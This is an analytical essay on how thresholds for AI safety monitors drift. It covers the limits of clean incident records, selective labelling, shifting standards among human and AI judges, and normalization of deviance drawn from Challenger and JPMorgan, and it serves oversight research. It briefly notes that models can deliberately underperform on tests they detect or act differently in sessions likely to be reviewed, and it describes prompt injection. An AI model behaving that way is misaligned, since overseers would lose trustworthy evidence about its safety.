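In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) built a small add-on for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. It uses the classifier's internal activity to estimate how likely each verdict is to conflict with the operator's written policy. The system raises an alarm if low-confidence verdicts become more common than in reference traffic. They tested it by mixing in material from ten categories of harm absent from the add-on's training, gradually raising that material's share of traffic from zero to 30%. The system raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new material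 had reached 11.5% of traffic. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs in which the traffic did not change.

After an alarm, the operator labels up to four batches of 300 fresh cases and refits the add-on. The operator accepts the new version only if its rates of catching violations and of blocking harmless material are no more than 5 percentage points worse than before the change. This is a good model for recalibration because the operator sets the performance requirement before the traffic changes. A new version passed 79 times out of 100, and the other 21 times the classifier itself needed retraining. Only 44 of the 79 versions that passed caught more violations than the versions they replaced.

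### What a clean record can rule out

Developers also have a simpler argument for relaxing a threshold, which is that nothing bad has happened. How much this proves depends mainly on the number of sessions. If the true rate of incidents is p and sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n.

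After 10,000 clean sessions, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a tool for estimating how many records meet some criterion, uses a 90% version with 2.3 in place of 3. The rate could still be 1 in 10,000, as in the example at the start. At that rate, 10,000 sessions would all be clean 37% of the time.

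The bound also assumes that the developer would have noticed every incident. If the monitor and its reviewers catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) shows how misleading a count of zero failures can be. The experiment was meant to expose models to random tool failures at several fixed rates, the lowest being 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000. At these three rates, no failures occurred in any of the 90 groups of trials. Failures were possible, but each group had at most 50 trials, and even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 95% of 50-trial groups will contain none.

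A clean record is much better evidence about common problems than about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean test should shift the odds between a worrying rate of harm and half that rate. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If it is 1 in 1,000, the same result multiplies them by only 1.3. A developer could therefore reasonably use a few thousand clean sessions to justify relaxing an alarm for clumsy file edits, but the same record would be almost no help in deciding whether to relax one for leaked passwords.

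The gap is wider for severe failures. A service with 10 million sessions a month and a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would have 3,000 incidents a month. The developer may be able to accept that many unwanted edits if users can undo them. But if each incident destroys a customer's data, even a rate a hundred times lower would be hard to accept, and ruling out a rate higher than that would take about a million sessions without an incident.

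Sessions are also rarely independent. Suppose the 10,000 sessions come from 100 customers who each ran 100 similar tasks. A standard approximation for the number of independent sessions that they are worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of sessions per customer and r is the correlation between the results of two sessions from the same customer. With r at just 0.1, the 10,000 sessions are worth about 917, and the upper bound rises from 3 to about 33 in 10,000. Failures with a common cause are harder still to allow for. A faulty update or a malicious instruction on a popular website could affect thousands of sessions on the same day, and clean sessions from before that day would not have revealed the danger.

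This can make published test results hard to use. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares results from several developers and finds that they count different things. One result comes from repeated attempts at a single task. Others count a task as a success for the model if any of up to 30 attempts succeeds. None of these counts can go directly into the formula as n. A reported rate of 0% with no number of trials can't supply n either, and it may be a small rate rounded down.

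A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If a model follows one strategy throughout a test, thousands of clean prompts are mostly evidence about that strategy, and adding more won't help much. Data from real use is less affected by this problem, which is a reason to recalibrate, but that advantage disappears if the model can tell which sessions people are likely to review.

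The clean record may also be due to the threshold, since a strict monitor may have prevented incidents by blocking the agent's riskiest actions. In that case, the record shows that the agent is safe with the strict monitor, but it is little evidence that the agent would be safe with a more lenient one. Space Shuttle managers made a related mistake when they took earlier safe flights as reassurance about damaged seals.

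Kaur's calculations suggest that deliberately trying to make a model do harm is a better way to gather evidence than waiting. Suppose a skilled tester could get a dangerous model to do harm in 90% of attempts and an acceptable model in only 10%. One attempt that produced no harm would be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark for a 1-in-1,000 harm. These rates are invented, and tests that separate dangerous models from acceptable ones this well may not exist for every kind of harm. But a developer who wants to relax a threshold for a serious harm would learn more from a few such attempts than from another month without incidents.

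### How raising a threshold hides missed violations

Deployment data can also make each recalibration appear to justify the next, because reviewers usually learn the truth only about sessions that the monitor flagged. This is selective labelling, and it occurs wherever a decision determines which outcomes people see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released, so the court's records can't show whether the decision was necessary.

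In a hypothetical case, a monitor gives 1,500 sessions a score of 0.6 or more each month, and 180 of them contain violations. The agent, its users and the scores stay the same for four months. In the first month, reviewers read all 1,500 sessions and find that only 5% of those scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 contain a violation, so the developer raises the threshold to 0.7 to save time.

| Month | Threshold | Sessions reviewed | Violations found | Share of reviewed sessions with a violation | Violations missed above 0.6 |
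|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1,500 | 180 | 12% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 700 | 140 | 20% | 40 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 300 | 100 | 33% | 80 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 120 |

In the second month, reviewers find 140 violations, down from 180, because the higher threshold hides some of them. If the developer concludes that the agent has improved, it has a reason to raise the threshold again. The count then falls further, which seems to support another increase. By the fourth month, the agent still commits as many violations as before, but reviewers miss 120 of them. Recorded violations have fallen by two thirds and most alerts are real, so both the agent and the monitor seem to have improved. The first increase may well have been sensible, given how few violations it hid, but the lower count that followed was not new evidence for raising the threshold again.

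The damage can be greater if the developer also retrains the monitor on the cases that people reviewed. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on selected cases can lead to a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows. Their example amounts to a lender with two types of applicant, one of which makes up 90% of the total. All the applicants would repay. The lender's model has a single setting, and turning it up raises the scores of the rare type and lowers those of the common type. The best setting is zero, since anything higher underrates the common type. But a lender who starts above zero lends only to the rare type, finds that they all repay, and turns the setting up to its maximum, even though the applicants haven't changed.

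Lenders see outcomes only for the people they accept, and a monitor's reviewers similarly see them only for the sessions it flags. Valdrighi and colleagues propose using known outcomes where they exist and assuming the worst within a plausible range for the rest. In simulated lending, this did nearly as well as knowing every outcome. The method depends on having a good range. With no information about the unseen cases, the range runs from none of them being violations to all of them. Older labels can narrow it if the developer is willing to assume that similar cases still turn out much as they used to.

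*Hidden Tails* (2026) applies a similar idea to the worst outcomes. Because people see only some results, a range of possible risks fits the same data, and the method calculates the lowest and highest. For the coding monitor in month 4, the 60 known violations would be only a minimum. A developer who reported the range instead of the 60 would have a much weaker argument for raising the threshold again, unless people had also reviewed a random sample of unflagged sessions.

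Sandoval and Topcu saw a related loop in their own system. After each successful repair, they added the new harmful material to the reference traffic, at the rate it had reached when the alarm went off, and then recalibrated the alarm. They ran five chains of repeated attacks. In the longest, which had four successful repairs, attack material eventually made up more than half of the reference traffic. Two chains ended when a new kind of attack, fraud in one and material harm in the other, raised no alarm. With no alarm there was no audit, and so no labels to show whether the attack was doing damage. Each repair had met the fixed requirement for accuracy, but the description of normal traffic had shifted with every attack.

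### When moving a threshold is a correction

Moving a threshold is a correction if it brings the monitor closer to a standard that the developer would defend without looking at the alarm count. To check this, people have to judge sessions on both sides of the threshold by a rule that has not changed. The developer must also decide in advance how many missed violations it can accept. The neonatal unit came close to this when it studied which alarms needed a response, widened the alarm limits and kept checking the babies' oxygen against the old target.

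The developer had set a limit of 3.0% for the coding agent whose out-of-scope rate has risen to 4.0%. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 actions, of which the monitor flagged 40. They find that users had clearly asked for 20 of the flagged actions, and that the monitor missed 2 violations. The true rate is 2.2%, and the developer can recalibrate the monitor to stop flagging the 20, provided it doesn't start to miss many more violations. If reviewers instead confirm 38 of the 40, the true rate is at least 3.8%. Raising the threshold would then reduce alarms but leave the agent above the limit.

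Sometimes a developer can't review every alert. Raising the threshold is still a correction if reviewers stop more harm as a result, as they did in the first example of 1,000 alerts. If they stop less harm, the change only keeps review within budget. That may be reasonable, but the developer should count the extra missed cases as a drawback and shouldn't cite the drop in alerts as evidence that the model is safer.

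Ordinary deployment data will seldom justify a more lenient threshold for rare and irreversible harms. Anthropic, for example, designed Claude Code's monitor never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

A review of deployment data is a real test if the developer would have lowered the threshold after finding too many missed violations. A developer that raises thresholds after quiet months but never lowers them after bad ones will end up with a lenient monitor regardless of how its models behave.

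## How people's standards shift as they judge AI output

A developer can check a threshold against a standard only if reviewers apply the same standard each time. But people often change their minds about what is good or acceptable as they judge. Some of these changes improve a criterion, while others only make it fit whatever the model produces.

### Criteria that people discover by grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for how grading outputs changes people's grading criteria. They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's answers. Nine professionals who had built products with language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud as they worked. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and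 describe each in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. Participants chose criteria and marked answers good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that matched their marks.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour. Two of them first required everything the model extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing answers that often broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most items. Another participant, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," had to rethink the rule on hashtags because the model sometimes dropped the symbol and listed "Nike" where the tweet said "#Nike".

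Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs. They argue that people need criteria to grade an answer but can't foresee every way an answer might go wrong, so their first criteria are vague or incomplete. Grading exposes the gaps, and people fill them. Which gaps they find depends on the answers they see, and therefore on the model and the prompt. A new model can produce answers that the old criteria don't cover, so the criteria may never be final. Teachers similarly revise a marking scheme as they read more students' work.

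Most of this is convincing, but the last step is more speculative because nobody followed the participants long enough to see whether their criteria settled. The argument also applies better to details than to basic requirements. A developer can decide before deployment that a coding agent must not delete a customer's database, even if the developer can't list every way the agent might do so.

Later work supports the basic observation. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people who used AI evaluators at work tried to refine an AI system's scores for material such as essays, job applications and patient records. They too discovered their criteria gradually, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?"

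### Whether new criteria fit only the outputs that inspired them

Criteria learned from a set of outputs may suit only those outputs. For example, the two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have had a good reason, but the model's frequent failure to meet the rule wasn't one. The hashtag rule, by contrast, was ambiguous from the start. The model's answers revealed the ambiguity, and the participant could resolve it by asking what the list was for.

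Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied both effects in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such professionals' services. Each participant wrote criteria for three prompts, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three AI answers to it. Five language models did the same.

Some of the later criteria were clearly corrections. After an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a rule against including them. But all the groups also began to write criteria that described features of the answers they saw. One answer began by calling a food product a poor choice, and a dietitian then required answers to say right away whether a product was ideal. The language models mostly based their criteria on what was already in the answers and,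 unlike the people, did not add criteria for what was missing or wrong.

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are criteria drift or overfitting, the machine-learning term for matching known examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers. Their study can't settle this because they didn't test whether the earlier or later criteria gave better evaluations. Also, since everyone saw the answers, some additions might have come from having more time to think. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any output and then return to look for errors and omissions.

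A developer can test a criterion written after review began by applying it to outputs that didn't influence it, preferably from another model. Suppose a reviewer starts with the rule that a coding agent may change only the files a user names. After reading 100 sessions, the reviewer also allows the agent to update the program's automated tests. This change improves the rule if users generally want the tests updated, whichever agent they use. But if the only argument for the change is that this agent always updates the tests, the reviewer has mistaken a description of the agent's usual behavior for a standard.

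### Harsher votes on unchanged models

People's standards can also rise. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt and compare answers from two models. Visitors can vote for either answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad, and they see the models' names only after voting.

Chen and colleagues kept the 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, meaning either dated releases that the vendor presents as unchanging or models with published weights. They tracked how votes on the same pair of models changed over time. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average of 17.1% over the whole period. Among 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024,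 the share rose for every pair and went from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The ranking of the models was much steadier. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, and the estimated trend in that share was 0.00 points a month. Allowing for uncertainty, the share could have risen or fallen by about 1.9 points over the 2024 data, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The evidence for a stable ranking comes mainly from 2024, because the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, when the site had few votes and few models.

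The rise in "both are bad" appears in many subsets of the votes:

| Votes on unchanged pairs | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| January to August 2024 only | 1.91 |
| Same voter, active for at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote | 1.25 |
| Easy prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |

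Individual voters became harsher, so an influx of fussier visitors alone cannot explain the rise. The site identifies voters by network address, however, so "the same voter" may sometimes be several people. The later newcomers arrived, the harsher they were from their first vote. Companies can change the settings around a fixed model, but this would often alter the length of its answers, and the rise persists among models whose answers stayed about as long. It also persists during periods when the website's design did not change.

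Harder prompts are the most plausible remaining alternative explanation for the rise. Adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of prompts and for conversation length reduces the rise only to 1.57 points. But the public data don't include the prompts, so Chen and colleagues couldn't compare votes on identical questions.

They also tested whether the change was common to all the models. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they used only pairs without that model to estimate how much harsher votes became each month, then subtracted this from the model's own results. The other models served as frozen references: because they hadn't changed, they could be used to detect a shift in the judging. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, and afterwards only three did. The correction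 would also remove the effect of harder prompts if they affected every model equally, so it can't show by itself that people had changed.

A developer who relied on the raw votes could therefore withdraw or retrain a model that hadn't deteriorated. Rising standards can also hide progress. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes on the site in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win.

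### Why an unchanged answer can stop being good enough

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of a vote. A voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b, and has an acceptance threshold r:

both are bad if the larger of q_a and q_b is less than r;

otherwise, A wins if q_a is greater than q_b.

Suppose answer A has a quality of 6 and the other answer has a quality of 5. A voter with a threshold of 5.5 picks A, but if the threshold rises to 6.5, the same voter rejects both. A higher threshold can therefore change whether a voter accepts an answer without changing how much better it is than the other. The stronger model's share of wins could still change, because the comparisons that drop out might differ from those that remain. The formula alone doesn't predict the flat share observed in 2024.

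Voters can also become harsher without raising r if they read more closely and notice more faults, which lowers q_a and q_b. Chen and colleagues call voters pickier in either case, and no one can tell from the votes which has happened. The difference matters a lot for oversight because a reviewer who notices more real faults is applying the old standard better, while one who raises r is applying a new standard.

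Adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book, is one possible reason why r might rise. According to the theory, people judge things against a reference level formed from all their experience of similar things. As people get used to better AI, their reference level rises and the same answer seems worse. This would explain why people who joined later were harsher from their first vote, since many had presumably used other AI products. Voters were no harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, which also fits a reference level that builds up slowly.

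However, nobody recorded which AI products the voters had used. The average quality of models on the site rose at an almost constant rate, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily over those months. The data also end in August 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. Standards may have kept rising or levelled off.

Comparisons seem safer than absolute scores when a developer wants to know whether one model is better than another. Chopra and colleagues cite several studies in which comparisons also produced more consistent rankings when AI did the judging. But deciding whether to release a model usually requires an absolute verdict. Voters might reliably prefer an agent that deletes one customer file a day to one that deletes ten, but the better agent could still be unacceptable.

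A rising standard is not necessarily an error. If users now need more from AI, their lower satisfaction is useful information, as Chen and colleagues point out, but the developer can't treat it as evidence that the model has gotten worse. Training data calls for the same caution, because an "acceptable" label from 2023 may reflect a lower standard than one from 2024.

### A repeated idea and a gain that disappeared

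Judges may also become more lenient, although the evidence for this is weaker. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, a researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea from a published paper. The human-written idea was the same both times, as a control, but nobody told the researchers that an idea would be repeated.

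After the first round, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match the researchers' ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. The researchers rated these ideas 0.29 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but they also rated the unchanged control 0.44 points higher. After subtracting each researcher's change on the control, the apparent gain became a loss of about 0.16 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

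The control's rise of 0.44 points was not statistically significant (P = 0.121). The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01, so despite its title, the study doesn't establish that the researchers became more lenient on average. The corrected result is also uncertain, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45 that includes the original gain of 0.29. The adjustment may have helped a little, but the results don't distinguish a small improvement from a change in the judges. The correction also assumes that researchers' ratings of AI ideas shift as much as their rating of the control, and they may have recognised the control the second time.

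Individual researchers were quite inconsistent in their scoring. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one person's score for the same idea would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the person's view had changed. Yet they found no significant change in how much weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

Some judges' standards shift less. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled uses of antithesis in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels, and 80 items came up twice without warning. One labeller gave the same label both times to 61 of them and the other to 67, with no significant shift towards or away from "annoying". Even so, the second labeller's rate of "annoying" labels on papers from 2026 was 5.6% in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day.

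### Judging quality and judging safety

Votes on answer quality may be a poor guide to how safety reviewers behave. An Arena voter loses nothing by rejecting both answers, whereas a safety reviewer who flags a session may create work for colleagues. Safety reviewers also look for something rare, and people's standards can shift when what they are looking for is rare.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018) that people often expand a concept when examples of it become less common. When blue dots became rare, participants began to count purple dots as blue. In another experiment, participants reviewed proposals for scientific studies, as an ethics board would. As unethical proposals became rarer, participants started to reject innocuous ones, Gilbert told the Harvard Gazette (2018). People's judgements shifted even when the researchers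 warned them about the effect and paid them to resist it. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports a similar expansion when symptoms became rarer, but the effects were small.

If reviewers of AI output respond in the same way, they may start to flag milder behaviour as a developer fixes the worst. The number of flags could then stay level even though the model had become safer. Reviewers might also do the opposite and stop flagging borderline cases if an agent overstepped more and more often. In a version of the dot experiment described in Scientific American, the concept of "blue" contracted when blue dots became more common, though an experiment with coloured dots is only weak evidence that reviewers would behave this way.

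Rarity can also make people miss things. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people usually become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, the reverse of what Levari and colleagues found. The direction of the shift can depend on whether people learn after each judgement if they were right. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Harmful AI sessions may be just as rare, and reviewers may seldom find out whether they judged one correctly.

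A developer can't assume that safety reviewers will become stricter just because Arena voters did. Reviewers may become more tolerant, for example because their organisation has got used to exceptions.

### AI judges that agree with one another

Many developers now use language models as judges because human review is slow and expensive. An AI judge with fixed weights and instructions doesn't adapt to better products as people might, but its standard can change when the developer updates it. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests two such updates: replacing the judge with a smaller model, and instructing the same model to grade more harshly and choose the lower score when in doubt.

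Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, also warn of meta-evaluation drift, in which AI judges that check other AI judges can become consistent with each other while moving away from human judgement. If the first judge agrees with people on 90% of cases, and the developer accepts each new judge that agrees with the previous one on 95%, agreement with people could fall as low as 70% after four replacements. This is the worst case, since some of the changes would probably be improvements, but the developer would need human labels to measure the actual agreement.

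Agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three AI judges rated legal reasoning about human rights cases. The AI judges agreed more with one another on comprehensiveness than the people did, scoring 0.41 against 0.09 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet each AI judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the human consensus, at 0.16 to 0.33. This may be partly because the human consensus was itself unreliable, which would limit how well any judge could match it.

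Checking one model's judgments with another company's model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that model judges from different vendors tended to make the same mistakes and agreed with each other more than with human labels.

AI judges can also fail to respond when the criterion changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the written criterion while leaving the conversation and the answer unchanged. The verdict should have flipped, but it stayed the same in 83.2% of cases with the Gemma model and 67.8% with LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty. Still, a developer who corrects a rule can't assume the AI judge will apply the correction.

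*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Claude Opus 4.5's scores for AI behaviour had a correlation of 0.84 with the average scores of 50 human raters. The AI and human scores were within one point of each other, on a five-point scale, in 84% of scenarios, but they matched on whether the behaviour was a pass, a fail or borderline in only 70% of scenarios.

All these comparisons between AI and human judges cover a single period, so they show that AI judges can differ from people but not how quickly a gap would grow. A high correlation can also occur despite a change in the judge's standard. If an updated judge gave every answer one extra point, its correlation with human scores would stay the same, but more answers would pass. *EuroExec* (2026) describes a related problem with an AI judge whose scores correlated strongly with people's. The judge rated the best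 models too high and the worst too low, and this exaggeration helped produce the strong correlation.

To detect such errors, a developer has to compare the AI judge's actual scores with human scores and record when people gave theirs. An AI judge that matched human verdicts from 2023 might seem too lenient to people in 2024, even if the judge hadn't changed.

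## Normalization of deviance: how repeated exceptions become the rule

Reviewers can change their standards without noticing, but an organisation can also lower a standard openly, one exception at a time, with a meeting and a written reason for each. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance: people come to treat departures from their organisation's own rules or expectations as normal. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven crew members.

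### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. The primary ring was supposed to hold the pressure, and the secondary ring was a backup. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither organization had originally expected hot gas to touch the rings, so both had expected no erosion.

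A test in 1977 had already shown that the joints opened slightly under pressure, when Thiokol had predicted that they would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design as it was. Thiokol doubted that the opening would cause significant problems, and NASA flew the shuttle with the same basic joint. The damage then got worse over several years:

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How managers responded |
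|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | They did not mention it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Two primary rings had eroded | They accepted that up to 0.090 inches of erosion was possible |
| January 1985 | Gas had got past primary rings and, for the first time, heated a secondary one | They called the condition "acceptable" |
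| April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | They restricted launches, then waived the restriction for every later flight |

After the February 1984 flight, Marshall concluded that erosion was no obstacle to further launches. It relied on a Thiokol calculation that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and on a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held its seal. That left a margin of about 5.5%, though only in a loose sense. Engineers normally measure a safety margin from the conditions they designed a part to withstand. Nobody had designed these rings to withstand any erosion, so the 0.090 figure was an estimate of how bad a fault could get.

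The estimate also assumed that the primary ring would seal. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal and eroded by nearly twice the supposed maximum. Engineers blamed the leak test done before launch, because at the pressure they had used, putty in the joint could hide a faulty ring. They doubled the pressure for later nozzle tests, but high-pressure tests also blew holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. The share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12% at the original test pressure to 56% at double that pressure and 88% at four times that pressure. Thiokol and NASA knew that the test could contribute to the damage, but they wanted to be sure that each ring could seal.

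Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded to the April damage with a launch constraint, a formal notice that staff must resolve a problem or justify flying with it. He then waived it for one flight after another. He told the Commission that reviewers had to check whether the latest damage was within their "experience base". Each damaged ring enlarged that base, and so widened the range of damage that reviewers could accept. A commissioner suggested that Mulloy's criteria for flight had gone up as the erosion increased. Mulloy agreed, for the case in which the primary ring had never sealed.

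The same thing could happen to the coding agent with a limit of 3.0% on out-of-scope actions. Suppose its developer reviews the limit every month and accepts any rate up to a tenth higher than the last one it accepted. After eight reviews, the developer could be accepting a rate of 6.4%, and the minutes of every meeting could truthfully record that the rate was close to previous experience.

### Why safe flights were poor evidence

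The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, called NASA's reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette". When a shuttle flew with eroded rings and came back, managers took this as a sign that the next flight was less risky, although the seals had not improved. Even 24 flights without a fault would have proved little, because they could rule out only a loss rate above about one in eight. And NASA's returning boosters carried evidence that the joint did not work as designed.

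Managers also looked at that evidence selectively. The night before Challenger launched with its joints at 31°F, they compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. Had they included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four flights at 63°F or below.

Thiokol's engineers at first advised against launching below 53°F, and they kept objecting after their managers reversed that advice. The officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' advice, their continued objections, or the recent history of damage. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

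### Whether the people involved broke the rules

Vaughan claims that the engineers and managers involved mostly followed NASA's procedures for assessing risk and believed that their decisions were sound. Each time they accepted some damage, they created a precedent for accepting slightly more. The decisions look like deviance to an outsider who sees them all together, but the insiders made them one at a time over several years. If she is right, stricter obedience to procedure would not have saved Challenger. Marshall's own definition of a launch constraint allowed a flight to go ahead if somebody supplied a sufficient rationale.

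The Commission's evidence supports this only in part. There were plenty of reviews and written rationales. But Marshall did not tell senior shuttle managers about the launch constraint, although NASA's rules required it to. An earlier waiver, from 1983, let the shuttle fly even though NASA had formally acknowledged that the joint had no dependable backup seal. Staff processed the waiver outside the board that normally handled such requests, although representatives of the board signed it.

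Thiokol and Marshall also appear to have handled the problem reports poorly. In December 1985 Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote a memo asking to close the erosion problem while his team was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, staff at Marshall recorded the problem as closed, so it did not come up as an open constraint at Challenger's final review. Mulloy said the entry was an error.

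*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the Commission concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. That conclusion blames individuals more than Vaughan does. The two accounts are partly compatible, because people can follow a poor procedure for years and also break it occasionally. Vaughan's explanation seems stronger on the gradual acceptance of erosion and weaker on why warnings failed to reach the people who made the final decision.

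### Replacing the measure after a breach

A limit can fail much faster if an organisation responds to a breach by changing how it measures risk. In January 2012, an investment office at JPMorgan Chase exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. Before the end of the month, the bank adopted a new model that roughly halved the office's figure and brought it back under the limit. The traders kept adding to their positions, which eventually lost about $6 billion. A US Senate subcommittee examined the case in a report published in 2013.

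NASA's managers came to accept a failed primary seal after years of small exceptions. JPMorgan kept its risk limit and ended a breach of it with a single change of model. A new model can be an improvement, and staff at the bank had argued that the old one overstated the risk, but they also had a strong reason to prefer whichever model ended the breach. A developer whose coding agent exceeds its 3.0% limit would be in a similar position if it switched to a monitor that reported 2.0% for the same actions. The developer would need to use human judgements of those actions to show that the new monitor was more accurate, and should treat the limit as breached until then.

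### Rehberger's argument about AI companies

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a December 2025 essay. As Willison (2025) reports in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable when it is not. A model may fail to follow its instructions, especially if an attacker has hidden other instructions in a web page or document the model reads, a technique called prompt injection. Companies let such models take consequential actions anyway. Usually nothing goes wrong, so vendors and customers mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security, and they relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time".

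This closely resembles Feynman's objection, and in some ways AI developers have worse evidence than NASA had. Engineers could recover a booster after a safe flight and measure the damage. If an agent reads a malicious web page and ignores it, nobody may know how close it came to obeying. The rate of attacks can also change abruptly, because attackers may have no interest in an agent that edits test files but start trying as soon as it can reach customers' bank details. A year without incidents is little help in predicting what would happen then. Willison worries that nobody will care about prompt injection until it causes a headline-grabbing loss.

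But much of what Rehberger describes may not be normalization of deviance. Vaughan's mechanism requires an earlier standard, a departure from it that people noticed, and a decision to accept that departure. A company that never required a person to approve an agent's actions may be reckless, but it has not lowered a standard. A company that drops human approval after testing a better safeguard may have raised its standard. Anthropic could cite its own study, in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did.

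Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, gives a similar justification for letting software decide when an agent needs permission. In *Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak argue that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. They are probably right, but a company that sells coding agents also benefits when its customers are interrupted less, so the argument needs supporting measurements. Rehberger's charge would best fit a company that had said a task needed human review, found that its agent could be tricked, and then dropped the review because no customer had complained.

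### How users' approval habits change

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, according to the study text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubles, but even experienced users don't interrupt the agent in about 91% of turns.

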